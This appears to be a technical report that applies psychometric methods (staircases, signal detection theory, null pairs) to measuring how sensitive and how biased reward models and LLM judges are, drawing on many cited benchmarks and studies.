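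A scalar reward model has no slot bias, but feature bias can have the same effect. If the better answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the rest, then in the formula a preference for length replaces the preference for the first slot.

The tester can avoid the problem by running two staircases at once on the signed difference, which is the quality of the first answer minus that of the second. One staircase lowers the difference after two "first" choices in a row and raises it after any "second" choice, so it settles where the judge chooses the first answer 70.7% of the time. The other does the reverse and settles where the judge chooses the first answer 29.3% of the time. For the judge with a c of −1, these points are at differences of −0.46 and −1.54. Their midpoint, −1, is the point of subjective equality and shows the slot bias. Half the gap between them is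 0.54, which is the threshold of an unbiased judge. Levitt used a pair like this with people who judged whether a voice came from the left or the right, and needed about 60 trials per test.

Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a yes/no task, reported in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*. They ran a two-down one-up staircase on 69 people, with a faint target on every trial. The staircase aimed for 70% accuracy, but at the contrast it produced, people were 84% accurate in a later test where half the trials had no target. A staircase that included trials without a target led to 71% accuracy. Tarasi and colleagues attribute the gap to people's reluctance to answer "yes", but part of it follows from how they defined accuracy. People rarely reported a target that wasn't there, so even a 70% detection rate would have given an overall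 accuracy of about 80%.

### Lapses and wrong labels

Lapses also raise the threshold, because the run moves to an easier level after every mistake they cause. With a lapse rate of 0.10, the two-down one-up rule settles where the evaluator would be right 73% of the time if it never lapsed, and the threshold rises by about 13%. In the simulations by Witton and colleagues, that lapse rate raised the average estimate after 20 reversals by 17%, from 14.1 to 16.5.

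A reward model's attention doesn't wander, but wrong labels in the test set have the same effect. If the tester has marked the wrong answer as better in 5% of pairs, the observed choices follow the same equation as those of an evaluator with a lapse rate of 0.10. Checking the pairs therefore helps keep the threshold estimate accurate, as well as the labels.

To estimate the lapse rate, Manning and colleagues mixed 16 very easy trials into each run, without letting them affect the level of the other trials. The lapse rate is twice the error rate on these easy trials. Their simulations also support fitting a curve at the end. At a lapse rate of 0.40, the average of the reversals was 0.56 degrees per second higher than the threshold from a fitted curve, and QUEST's own estimate was 2.57 higher. With no lapses, the average of the reversals was 0.06 higher.

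### Running a staircase on an evaluator

No published study appears to have run a staircase on a reward model or an LLM judge. One of the nearest precedents is *Prediction of progressive lens performance from neural network simulations* (2021), which tested an image classifier on an eye chart. The network classified which way the gap in a ring pointed, in images blurred to simulate a spectacle lens. The gap shrank after correct answers and grew after wrong ones, and its size after 30 trials gave the visual acuity. This procedure would need several changes to work with written answers.

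The tester should draw a new prompt for every trial, so that differences between prompts act as the noise. With a scalar reward model, a staircase that used only one prompt would usually end up alternating between two neighbouring levels. This would show the number of errors at which the model's preference flips for that prompt, not a threshold for prompts in general. The prompts at every level must come from the same mix, or a change of topic could look like a change in difficulty.

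Human experimenters often interleave several staircases at random so that people can't anticipate the next trial. People's forced choices depend on earlier trials. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* quotes a report that observers tended to avoid the option they had just chosen correctly. Earlier pairs can't affect an LLM judge that sees each pair in a new conversation, but they might affect one that judges many pairs in a single conversation.

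Interleaving is still a useful check on convergence. Paire and colleagues interleaved three staircases, one starting far above the expected value, one far below it and one near it. If such runs on an evaluator settle at different levels, they were too short or the ladder is faulty.

Levitt calls only one assumption essential, that correct choices become more likely as the difference grows. Written answers can violate it. Two of the judges tested by Taşaltı and colleagues accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning also contained it. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time at three planted errors but only 60% at five. A staircase that starts at eight will keep turning back at five and may never reach three. Running a few dozen trials at every level beforehand would reveal such a dip.

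The ladder may also lack small enough differences. If an evaluator reliably notices a single planted error, the run reaches the bottom and stays there, and averaging its reversals would give a meaningless number. Manning and colleagues excluded estimates outside the range they had tested, many of them from adults who were too good at the task. The tester can report that the evaluator's threshold is below one error, or create smaller errors.

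### When a fixed grid is better

A staircase takes fewer trials than measuring a full curve. Witton and colleagues estimate that a full curve takes perhaps more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels, while their 20-reversal staircase took an average of 67 trials in total. The saving matters because an LLM judge needs a separate call for every pair and order, and comparisons by people cost even more.

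For a scalar reward model, a fixed grid is usually better than a staircase. Suppose the tester has 500 prompts, each with a correct answer and eight copies containing one to eight planted errors. The model scores each text once, giving 4,500 scores. The nine versions of each answer form 36 pairs, or 18,000 comparisons in all. Comparisons from the same prompt are not independent, so the tester has to treat each prompt as a cluster. But they show the whole curve, including any dips and the error rate on easy pairs. The tester can also use the same pairs for every reward model, while a staircase would give each model a different set.

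A grid can also be practical for prompted models if the tester can read their probabilities. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used the log-probabilities of the possible replies to study how multimodal language models compared images that differed by controlled amounts. Each trial gave a graded measure of the evidence as well as a choice. A staircase doesn't use that measure because it responds only to whether the choice was correct.

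When people have to check the test pairs, a staircase also reduces their work by less than it reduces the number of trials. The tester can't know in advance which level a run will need next, so checked pairs must be ready at every level. If a program can plant the errors by a fixed rule, most of this extra work is unnecessary, because the program can produce each pair during the run.

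## How small a quality difference can current evaluators detect?

The smallest quality difference that current evaluators can detect depends heavily on the kind of difference. Some LLM judges almost always notice when an answer lacks one required element, but most don't notice when "may" has been removed from a scientific claim. Scalar reward models have many reported accuracy figures but apparently no published psychometric function.

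### One missing requirement

The requirement ladders of Usami and colleagues come closest to a psychometric function for LLM judges. Three judges compared pairs of answers that differed by one to five requirements, with each pair shown in both orders. The judges could also declare a tie, so this was not a strict forced choice. Ties counted as misses.

| Judge | Correct, one requirement apart | Correct, five requirements apart |
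|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two Qwen judges have a 75% threshold of one requirement or less, and the ladder has no smaller step to locate it more precisely. Llama's threshold is above one requirement, but slot bias may explain much of that. When two answers met the same requirements, Llama chose the same slot in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs. Under the equal-variance model, a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 93% of the time and scores 0.61 would score 0.77 without its bias. The study was small, with ten artificial tasks and therefore only ten pairs at a gap of five.

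A stricter prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's score at the smallest quality gap from 0.94 to 0.50, because the model declared ties in cases it had previously judged correctly. This looks like a shift in criterion, although Usami and colleagues point out that two prompts are too few to show that sensitivity stayed the same.

In their test on 102 length-matched pairs from RewardBench 2, the strict prompt told the judge to name a winner only if one answer had a material advantage. Out of 204 verdicts, this prompt reduced Qwen2.5-32B's correct choices from 168 to 120 and its wrong ones from 35 to 16, while ties rose from 1 to 67. When the judge named a winner, its accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. A second judge, Qwen3.6-35B, made more wrong choices as well as more ties under the strict prompt, so strictness can change more than the threshold for naming a winner.

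Removing the tie option avoids this problem. A scalar reward model almost never produces a tie unless a developer adds a tolerance. *Discretizing Reward Models* uses a tolerance of 0.10 on a normalised scale, and its measure of how well a model separates answers depends on that choice.

### A claim that goes slightly too far

Chen and colleagues used their edited scientific claims to test seven LLM judges across four domains. They calculated two figures for each judge:

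- Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits, such as a change of format, that leave the verdict unchanged.
- Response, R, is the share of claim-changing edits that alter the verdict.

Neither S nor R means much alone, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

The balance between S and R also depends on the cut-off between verdicts. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade and applied their own cut-offs, which gave a curve of possible S and R values for each judge. They compared judges at points where S was at least 0.90, because the default settings are arbitrary points on different curves. ROC curves serve the same purpose.

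On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had confirmed.

| Judge | S | R | R for wider scope | R for firmer commitment | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 1.54 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.62 |
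| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 1.07 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.71 |

The last column gives d′ = z(R) − z(1 − S), which counts a changed verdict as a hit after a claim-changing edit and as a false alarm after a harmless one. This adjusts for the remaining differences in invariance and changes the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash responded to more than twice as many changed claims as Llama 4 Scout, but it also responded to more harmless edits, so its d′ is slightly lower. Small differences in d′ are unreliable because there were only 96 harmless edits and each S depends on just two to nine changed verdicts.

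The grades were a source of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature zero. GLM-4.7 Flash's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs. The seven judges are mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger judges may respond to more of the edits.

The judges responded more often to edits that widened a claim's scope than to edits that made its commitment firmer, with average responses of 0.383 and 0.262. The difference of 0.121 has an interval of 0.052 to 0.189 and is positive for all seven judges, though it is only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. The size of the edits doesn't explain the difference, since the median change in length was about 5% for both groups. Responses also varied within each group. Changing "some" to "all" or extending a claim to another domain altered 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge altered only 21.0%. Removing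 the conditions of a finding, which counts as a firmer commitment, altered 37.9%, more than two of the four kinds of scope edit did.

Another model in the study checked the edits by comparing each original sentence directly with its edited version. It marked the edited sentence as claiming more in 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 commitment edits. People had not labelled all these pairs, so some of the edits may have failed. In an earlier version of the check, the model rejected all 12 commitment edits, each time with a note that acknowledged the change but described it as unimportant. An evaluator may therefore detect a difference in wording without treating it as a difference in quality, and its choices alone would not show whether it had detected the difference.

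### The breadth of a judge's quality scale

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied seven LLM judges that rated texts and images one at a time. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the properties of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here, the rated text or image takes the place of the student, and the judge with a particular prompt takes the place of the question. The model is

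P(rating of at least k) = σ(α(θ − β_k))

where θ is the quality of the item, α is how sharply the ratings respond to quality, and β_k is the quality at which the judge gives a rating of k or more half the time. Each step of the rating scale thus has its own psychometric function, with α as its slope and β_k as a criterion. Unlike in a forced-choice test, nobody knows θ beforehand, and the model has to infer it from the ratings.

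To compare a judge with people, Choi and colleagues calculated a range for each by subtracting the median θ of the items with the lowest rating from the median θ of those with the highest. They then divided the judge's range by the human range. The ratios ran from 0.86 to 4.40, and nearly all were above 1. The researchers call judges with ratios above 1 "insensitive", which is confusing because such a ratio means that the judge's scale is wider than people's.

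A wide scale doesn't show that a judge can detect small differences. A judge that gives its highest and lowest ratings only to extreme cases will have a wide scale. Very consistent ratings may also widen it, because the model then pulls its estimates of θ less strongly towards the average.

The judges separated images widely and consistently, but apparently by something other than what people meant by quality. The ratio was highest, at 3.47 to 4.40, when the judges rated the visual quality of edited images, and the standard reliability statistic was also high, at 0.80 to 0.93. Yet on the image tasks, the correlation between the judges' ratings and people's was close to zero, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on the text tasks.

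### One wrong step in a formal proof

Mathematical proofs written in the language Lean 4 don't need human labels, because a program can check every step. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) contains 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof, 50 for each of five kinds of error. In the minimal-change pairs, a language model altered a single point in a correct proof, for example by citing one assumption instead of another, and the checker confirmed that the altered proof failed. The study tested prompted language models and models trained as judges, but not scalar reward models.

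A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct proof in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the first proof would score zero.

| Judge | One small change | Python code instead of a Lean proof | Long, elaborate wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 38% | 36% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 96% | 20% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 100% | 2% |

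GPT-5.2's 26% on small changes is what guessing would produce, but the rule also penalises slot bias, so the figure doesn't prove that the model detected no difference. Ulusan and colleagues report separate rates for the two orders only for all five kinds of error combined. Across all five, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second, which gives a d′ of 1.10 and a c of −0.26. GPT-5.2's d′ was 0.52. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write such proofs, chose the first proof on almost every trial and had a d′ of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

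The smallest edit was not always the hardest to detect. CompassJudger-14B did much better with a single wrong reference than with a long wrong proof.

### What benchmark scores show about scalar reward models

RewardBench 2 is a standard source of accuracy figures for scalar reward models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as a benchmark of 1,865 cases in six categories. Each case outside the ties category has one good answer and three rejected ones, so guessing would score 25%. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that many scalar reward models score above 90% on safety and relevance to the question, but typically below 50% on following precise instructions.

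Signal detection theory can convert these scores into d′. If all four answers have the same independent noise and the three rejected answers are equally bad, the probability of choosing the good one is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)³ dx

Here x is the evidence for the good answer, φ(x − d′) is how likely that value is, and Φ(x)³ is the probability that all three rejected answers fall below it. A score of 90% corresponds to a d′ of 2.45, or 96% correct in pairs. A score of 50% corresponds to a d′ of 0.84, or 72% correct in pairs. A reward model that scored 90% in one category and 50% in another would be about three times as sensitive in the first, if the quality gaps were equally large.

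The benchmark doesn't measure how much worse the rejected answers are, which is its main omission. A low score can therefore mean that the model is insensitive or that the answers are very similar. Surface clues such as length may also account for part of the d′.

Other benchmarks have the same gap:

- According to *Open Rubric System*, scalar reward models do much worse on RM-Bench's hard pairs than on its easy ones. *RightDiff* describes the difficulty levels as steps in how subtle the error is. In the original design by Liu and colleagues, however, the levels differ in style, and the hard pairs give the wrong answer the more polished presentation. The drop is therefore evidence of feature bias.
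- On *RMGAP*, which covers a range of different preferences, the best scalar reward model chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs, equivalent to a d′ of 0.74.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether evaluators prefer the answer that suits a particular user. Three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar reward models, scored between 61% and 72%.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) comes closer to a graded test. It criticises yes-or-no comparisons for missing degrees of quality. It compares reward models' rankings of several answers with a known order, which is based on how well each answer meets specific writing requirements. However, the size of the quality difference between adjacent answers in that order is unknown.

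Scoring answers one at a time can also hide small differences. *RRC* (2026) examined generative reward models that use the probability of a favourable label as the score. The probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, which made answers of similar quality hard to separate. A forced choice can still recover the order if the scores differ in a late decimal place, but rounding them would produce a tie.

### Why the results differ so much

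On the ladder, the prompt lists what the answer must contain, so a judge can check each item. But removing "may" from a claim leaves a fluent sentence with no visible gap, and a judge has to compare the strength of the claim with the strength of the evidence to see the fault. For this reason, Chen and colleagues predicted before the experiment that judges would miss such deletions.

Visibility is only part of the explanation. An added word such as "substantially" is easy to spot, yet it changed only 23.5% of verdicts. The judges may have given overstatement little weight, like the model that dismissed all 12 commitment edits.

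The studies' designs also exaggerate the contrast between their results. Usami's judges saw both answers together, while Chen's judges graded sentences, which makes small differences harder to detect. The two scales have different baselines. A judge that guessed would be right half the time on the ladder, but a judge that reacted equally to harmless and meaningful edits would have an R of only 0.055 at the average invariance. Converted to d′, a ladder score of 0.94 is about 2.2, while Chen's seven judges average about 1.1. The difference is still large, but smaller than 0.94 against 0.319 suggests.

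Some unmet requirements are harder to detect than others. A missing telephone number is easy to spot, but checking a word limit requires counting. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, a version of Qwen3.5-35B agreed with RewardBench 2's labels in 86% of 970 comparisons, but in only 59% of the 154 that tested precise instructions. A strict prompt lowered agreement on those 154 to 38%.

A tester also can't rely on what is hard for people to rate to predict what will be hard for an LLM judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared human raters with 17 LLM judges on 1,600 news summaries. They called a case hard for a group if the group's ratings differed from a fitted model's predictions by more than the group's median difference. Checking a summary's consistency with its source was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for people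 in 51%, but rating coherence was hard for the judges in 35% of cases and for people in 57%.

An evaluator's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of difference. A developer who wants a reward model to penalise overconfident claims has to test it with overconfident claims, because a low threshold for missing facts is weak evidence of how the model will score overconfidence.

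## What does an evaluator choose when two answers are equally good?

An evaluator forced to choose between two equally good answers must choose based on something other than quality. Testers identify that basis with null pairs, in which neither answer is better. Ordinary pairs can't show it, because forced choices don't record how often an evaluator is indifferent. For example, an LLM judge that picks answer A over answer B in 60% of trials may prefer A in those trials and B in the other 40%. Or it may prefer A in 20% of trials, have no preference in the other 80%, and split those evenly. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices alone cannot distinguish such cases, however many the tester collects.

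In the graded model from earlier, a null pair has a quality difference Δq of zero, so the choice depends only on the feature term, the slot term and lapses. If two water shut-off notices are both complete but one has polite padding, the judge from the earlier example picks the padded one 89% of the time when it comes first and 78% when it comes second.

The two answers in a null pair can be exact duplicates or different answers of equal worth. Exact duplicates are certain to be equally good, but they can't test an ordinary scalar reward model, which gives identical texts identical scores by construction. Different answers can test it, because two different texts almost never get exactly the same score, but somebody first has to establish that the answers are equally good. Usami and colleagues excluded 51 pairs of answers that a benchmark had labelled correct, because nobody had independently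 checked that the answers were equivalent.

### Perfect ranking with unequal scores

A scalar reward model picks a winner in nearly every null pair, so a single choice is weak evidence of bias. If it picks the longer answer in 80 of 100 null pairs, it has a feature bias. If its choices don't follow any feature the tester recorded, they look random, even though the score gaps may be large. The tester therefore needs the scores as well as the choices.

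*Discretizing Reward Models* defines two measures that use the scores. Both treat a gap of up to ε as a tie:

- Discriminative ability, D, is the probability that the better answer scores higher than the worse one by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that the scores of two equally good answers differ by no more than ε. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be oversensitive. For example, suppose quality comes in whole levels, and each extra level raises the average score by s. Other properties of an answer shift its score by an amount drawn uniformly from −s/2 to s/2. We measure ε in units of s.

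If one answer is a level better than the other, the gap in score is s plus the difference between the two deviations. That difference is never below −s, so the better answer always wins. The gap falls below ε only when the deviations almost cancel the whole level, which happens with probability ε²/2. If the answers are equally good, only the difference between the deviations remains, and it exceeds ε in either direction with probability (1 − ε)². Therefore:

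D = 1 − ε²/2

Specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε)

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

With no tolerance, this reward model would score 100% on a benchmark in which every pair has a winner, but it would never recognise a tie. With a larger tolerance, it would recognise more ties but miss some real differences, and the average of the two measures never exceeds 5/6. If there are only two quality levels, a cut-off halfway between them would work better. Replacing each score with "high" or "low" would bring both measures to 100%, but a developer would have to know where the levels lie.

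The paper's example with real reward models is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers name players who won a singles or doubles title that year. Skywork V1, a scalar reward model, gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, −19.3, a gap of 18 points between two correct answers. Jack Sock, who won nothing there in 2019, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt was 83.3% and its specificity 25%.

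Djokovic could seem the more natural answer, since many people who ask about Wimbledon mean the singles. The paper attributes such preferences to personal context, subjective interpretation or bias, not to a difference in quality. Specificity therefore depends on which answers are treated as equally good.

*Discretizing Reward Models* ran a larger test on the Ties category of RewardBench 2, where a prompt can have several correct answers and has at least three wrong ones. It treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad, and set the tolerance at a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt.

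| Reward model | D, original scores | Specificity, original scores | D, grouped scores | Specificity, grouped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

With their original scores, all four models separated correct from wrong answers well, but they gave noticeably different scores to equally good answers more than half the time. The simple model predicts a similar result. With two quality levels, its scores span at most 2s, so a tenth of the spread is an ε of at most 0.2. At ε = 0.2, D is 98% and specificity is 36%. The measured specificity may be somewhat too low because some wrong answers are probably worse than others.

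### Grouping scores into levels

The last two columns of the table show a method that *Discretizing Reward Models* proposes for reducing oversensitivity without training a new reward model:

1. Score each answer four times with dropout on, so that 2% of the network's units are off at random each time, and calculate the standard deviation of the four scores.
2. For each pair of answers, use the scores and standard deviations to calculate the probability that the true gap is smaller than a set size, Δ.
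3. Put answers in the same group only if this probability is above a set level for every pair in the group.
4. Replace the scores with whole numbers that follow the order of the groups' average scores.

For the two Skywork models, Δ was 10 points and the required probability was 80%. Suppose two answers score 6 points apart, and each score has a standard deviation of 2. The gap then has a standard deviation of 2.83, so the probability that it is under 10 points is Φ((10 − 6)/2.83), or about 92%. This is above 80%, so the answers can share a group. If they were 8 points apart, the probability would be about 76%, too low for them to share a group.

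Dropout partly determines how wide the groups are, but random noise is not the main cause of oversensitivity. Averaging the four dropout scores should have reduced such noise and brought the scores of equally good answers closer together, yet specificity did not improve for any of the four models that had these averages. The gaps between equally good answers are therefore mostly stable preferences of the trained network.

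Grouping also reduced discriminative ability, most of all for GRM, which lost 14 points while its specificity nearly doubled. Skywork V1 also did worse on a stricter measure, the share of prompts on which every correct answer scores above every wrong one. That share fell from 99% to 74.5%, because a single group that contains both a correct and a wrong answer is enough to fail a prompt. The values of Δ and the required probability came from just 13 handwritten prompts, so other values might balance specificity and discriminative ability better. The same paper also trained language models on grouped scores, which is a more direct test of whether grouping is useful.

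### Why exact duplicates are too easy for many judges

An LLM judge can favour one of two identical answers because of their positions. Usami and colleagues call this "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. In their study with requirement ladders, the three judges called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-empty answers, but Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in every pair of empty answers and every pair that contained only spaces. Combining the three types of duplicate would have given Llama-3.1-8B a misleading error rate of 67%.

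The judges did much worse on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. The table sorts these pairs by how each judge chose when the two answers were presented in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same slot won twice | A winner in one order, a tie in the other | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
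| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

A judge can evidently detect that two texts are identical without detecting that two different texts are equally good. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner almost as often as Llama-3.1-8B, but the causes differed. In 27 pairs, Qwen2.5-14B consistently chose one wording over the other, which suggests a feature bias, or perhaps a real difference in quality that the checklist missed.

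Judges can recognize that two different answers are equally good when equivalence has a precise meaning. Usami and colleagues checked a set of short programs by computer, and three newer judges called all 96 pairs of equivalent programs a tie, whichever program came first. The prompts told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency, which removed most of the reasons for preferring one program.

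A judge that always calls a tie would get a perfect result on duplicates, so that result alone doesn't show that a judge is useful. For each of 102 length-matched pairs from RewardBench 2, Usami and colleagues therefore had each judge compare the better answer with the worse one and with an exact copy of the better answer. They used the strict prompt described earlier and a neutral one that asked for a tie if the answers were substantially equivalent. They considered a judge useful only if the lower confidence limit on its rate of correct choices was at least 75%, with ties counted as failures.

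| Judge and prompt | Duplicates with a winner | Correct choices | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | 82.4% |

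Neither Qwen judge picked a winner between duplicate answers, but both missed the standard for usefulness under the strict prompt, Qwen3.6-35B by only half a point. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate judge in the table, but also the only one to pick winners between duplicates. It did so in 2 of 102 cases, too many to establish that its true error rate was below the required 5%, though it may have been.

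### Separating slot from content

A preference for an answer moves with the answer when the tester swaps the order, while a preference for a slot stays where it is. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, use this to separate the two. Their judges compared each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt and gave one of five verdicts, from +2 if the answer in slot A was much better to −2 if the one in slot B was. Let v₁ be the verdict when the tested answer is in slot A, and v₂ the verdict when it is in slot B. If q is the preference for the tested answer and b is the preference for slot A, then:

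v₁ = q + b and v₂ = −q + b

q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2

For example, an answer that gets +2 in slot A and a tie in slot B has a q of 1 and a b of 1. Earlier, the same arithmetic gave the slot term from the log odds of H and F. Testing only one order cannot separate q from b. Testing both orders can, but q still includes every effect that follows the answer from one slot to the other, so it contains feature bias as well as sensitivity to quality.

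Gondara and colleagues ran 500 pairs in both orders for each of three judges. They also had each judge compare 4,000 answers with themselves.

| Judge | Average q | Average b | Correlation of q with the gap in GPT-4's ratings | Ties when an answer met itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

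The negative values of q are expected because the reference answers were better than average. Nemotron's verdicts depended mostly on the slot and hardly on the answer. Its average verdict was +0.92 when both slots held the same answer, close to the b of +0.89 from different answers, so the duplicates measured its slot bias well. Qwen3.5-9B called a tie on almost every duplicate but still favored slot B when the answers differed. A judge can therefore pass a duplicate test and still have a slot bias when it compares different answers.

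The formulas assume equal steps between verdicts. They become inaccurate near the ends of the scale, because a judge that already gives +2 can't go any higher.

Slot bias can decide the winner if the order of the answers is not balanced. Gondara and colleagues also ran tournaments in which each answer always took slot A against the answers listed after it. Each prompt had four answers, so without slot bias each place in the list should produce a quarter of the winners. The first-listed answer won 67.5% of the tournaments judged by Nemotron, and the last-listed answer won 44.6% of those judged by DeepSeek.

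### How often a verdict should reverse

A simpler check is to count how often a judge picks a different answer after the tester swaps the order. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compare two explanations for such reversals. Suppose a judge has no slot bias but is noisy, and picks its preferred answer with probability p each time. It reverses when it picks the preferred answer in exactly one of the two orders:

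Reversal rate from noise = 2p(1 − p)

This is never above 50%, even if p varies between pairs. Now suppose a judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability f. It reverses whenever it picks the same slot twice:

Reversal rate from slot-following = f² + (1 − f)²

This is never below 50%. A rate above 50% therefore rules out independent noise as the only cause.

Awuni and colleagues measured reversal rates of 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. If Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 chose by slot alone, their values of f would be about 0.88 and 0.63.

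A reversal rate below 50% can come from order bias, noise, or both. Take the judge from earlier that picks the first answer 90% of the time when it is better and 40% when it is worse. If trials are independent, it picks the first slot in both orders 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time and the second slot in both orders 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of the time, so its reversal rate is 42%. An unbiased judge with a p of 0.7 also has a reversal rate of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, but its reversals are split evenly, with 21% of pairs going to each slot. The tester should therefore report how many reversals favored each slot. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, every reversal is an effect of order rather than noise.

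### Slot bias in named judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges rated the answers on five criteria, such as relevance and overall quality, and could call a tie. The table shows nine of the twelve judges, all models from 2024 and 2025.

| Judge | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | Verdict unchanged by the swap |
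|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 7.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |

Slot bias was strong in the small models and weak in the most capable ones, and GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second slot. Qwen3-32B favoured the two slots about equally, but it still changed its verdict after nearly a third of the swaps, mostly by switching between picking a winner and declaring a tie.

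Averaged over the judges, the bias was more than three times as strong when the question was about relevance as when it was about naturalness, and it was stronger in English than in Hindi. A slot bias measured on one set of prompts may therefore not hold for the same judge on another.

### Order effects as indifference

So far, this report has treated a preference for the first or second position as an error. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue instead that language models express indifference this way when they have to choose. Their study asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, not which of two written answers was better.

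In Mazeika and colleagues' main example, GPT-4o chose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and answered "A" whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. In comparisons without a clear preference, GPT-4o generally leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". The researchers also fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the choices of many language models. Averaging the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, made the fitted model much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues take this improvement as strong evidence that the language models were expressing indifference.

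Zhang and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a bias that adds a constant to every comparison. That account also predicts Mazeika's results. A constant bias towards "A" decides the choice when the options are nearly equal, but a large enough difference overrides it, as $10,000 did. Averaging the orders would also improve the fit, because it cancels the bias whatever its cause. Forced choices cannot distinguish a tie-breaking habit from a shifted cut-off, so settling the question requires other kinds of data.

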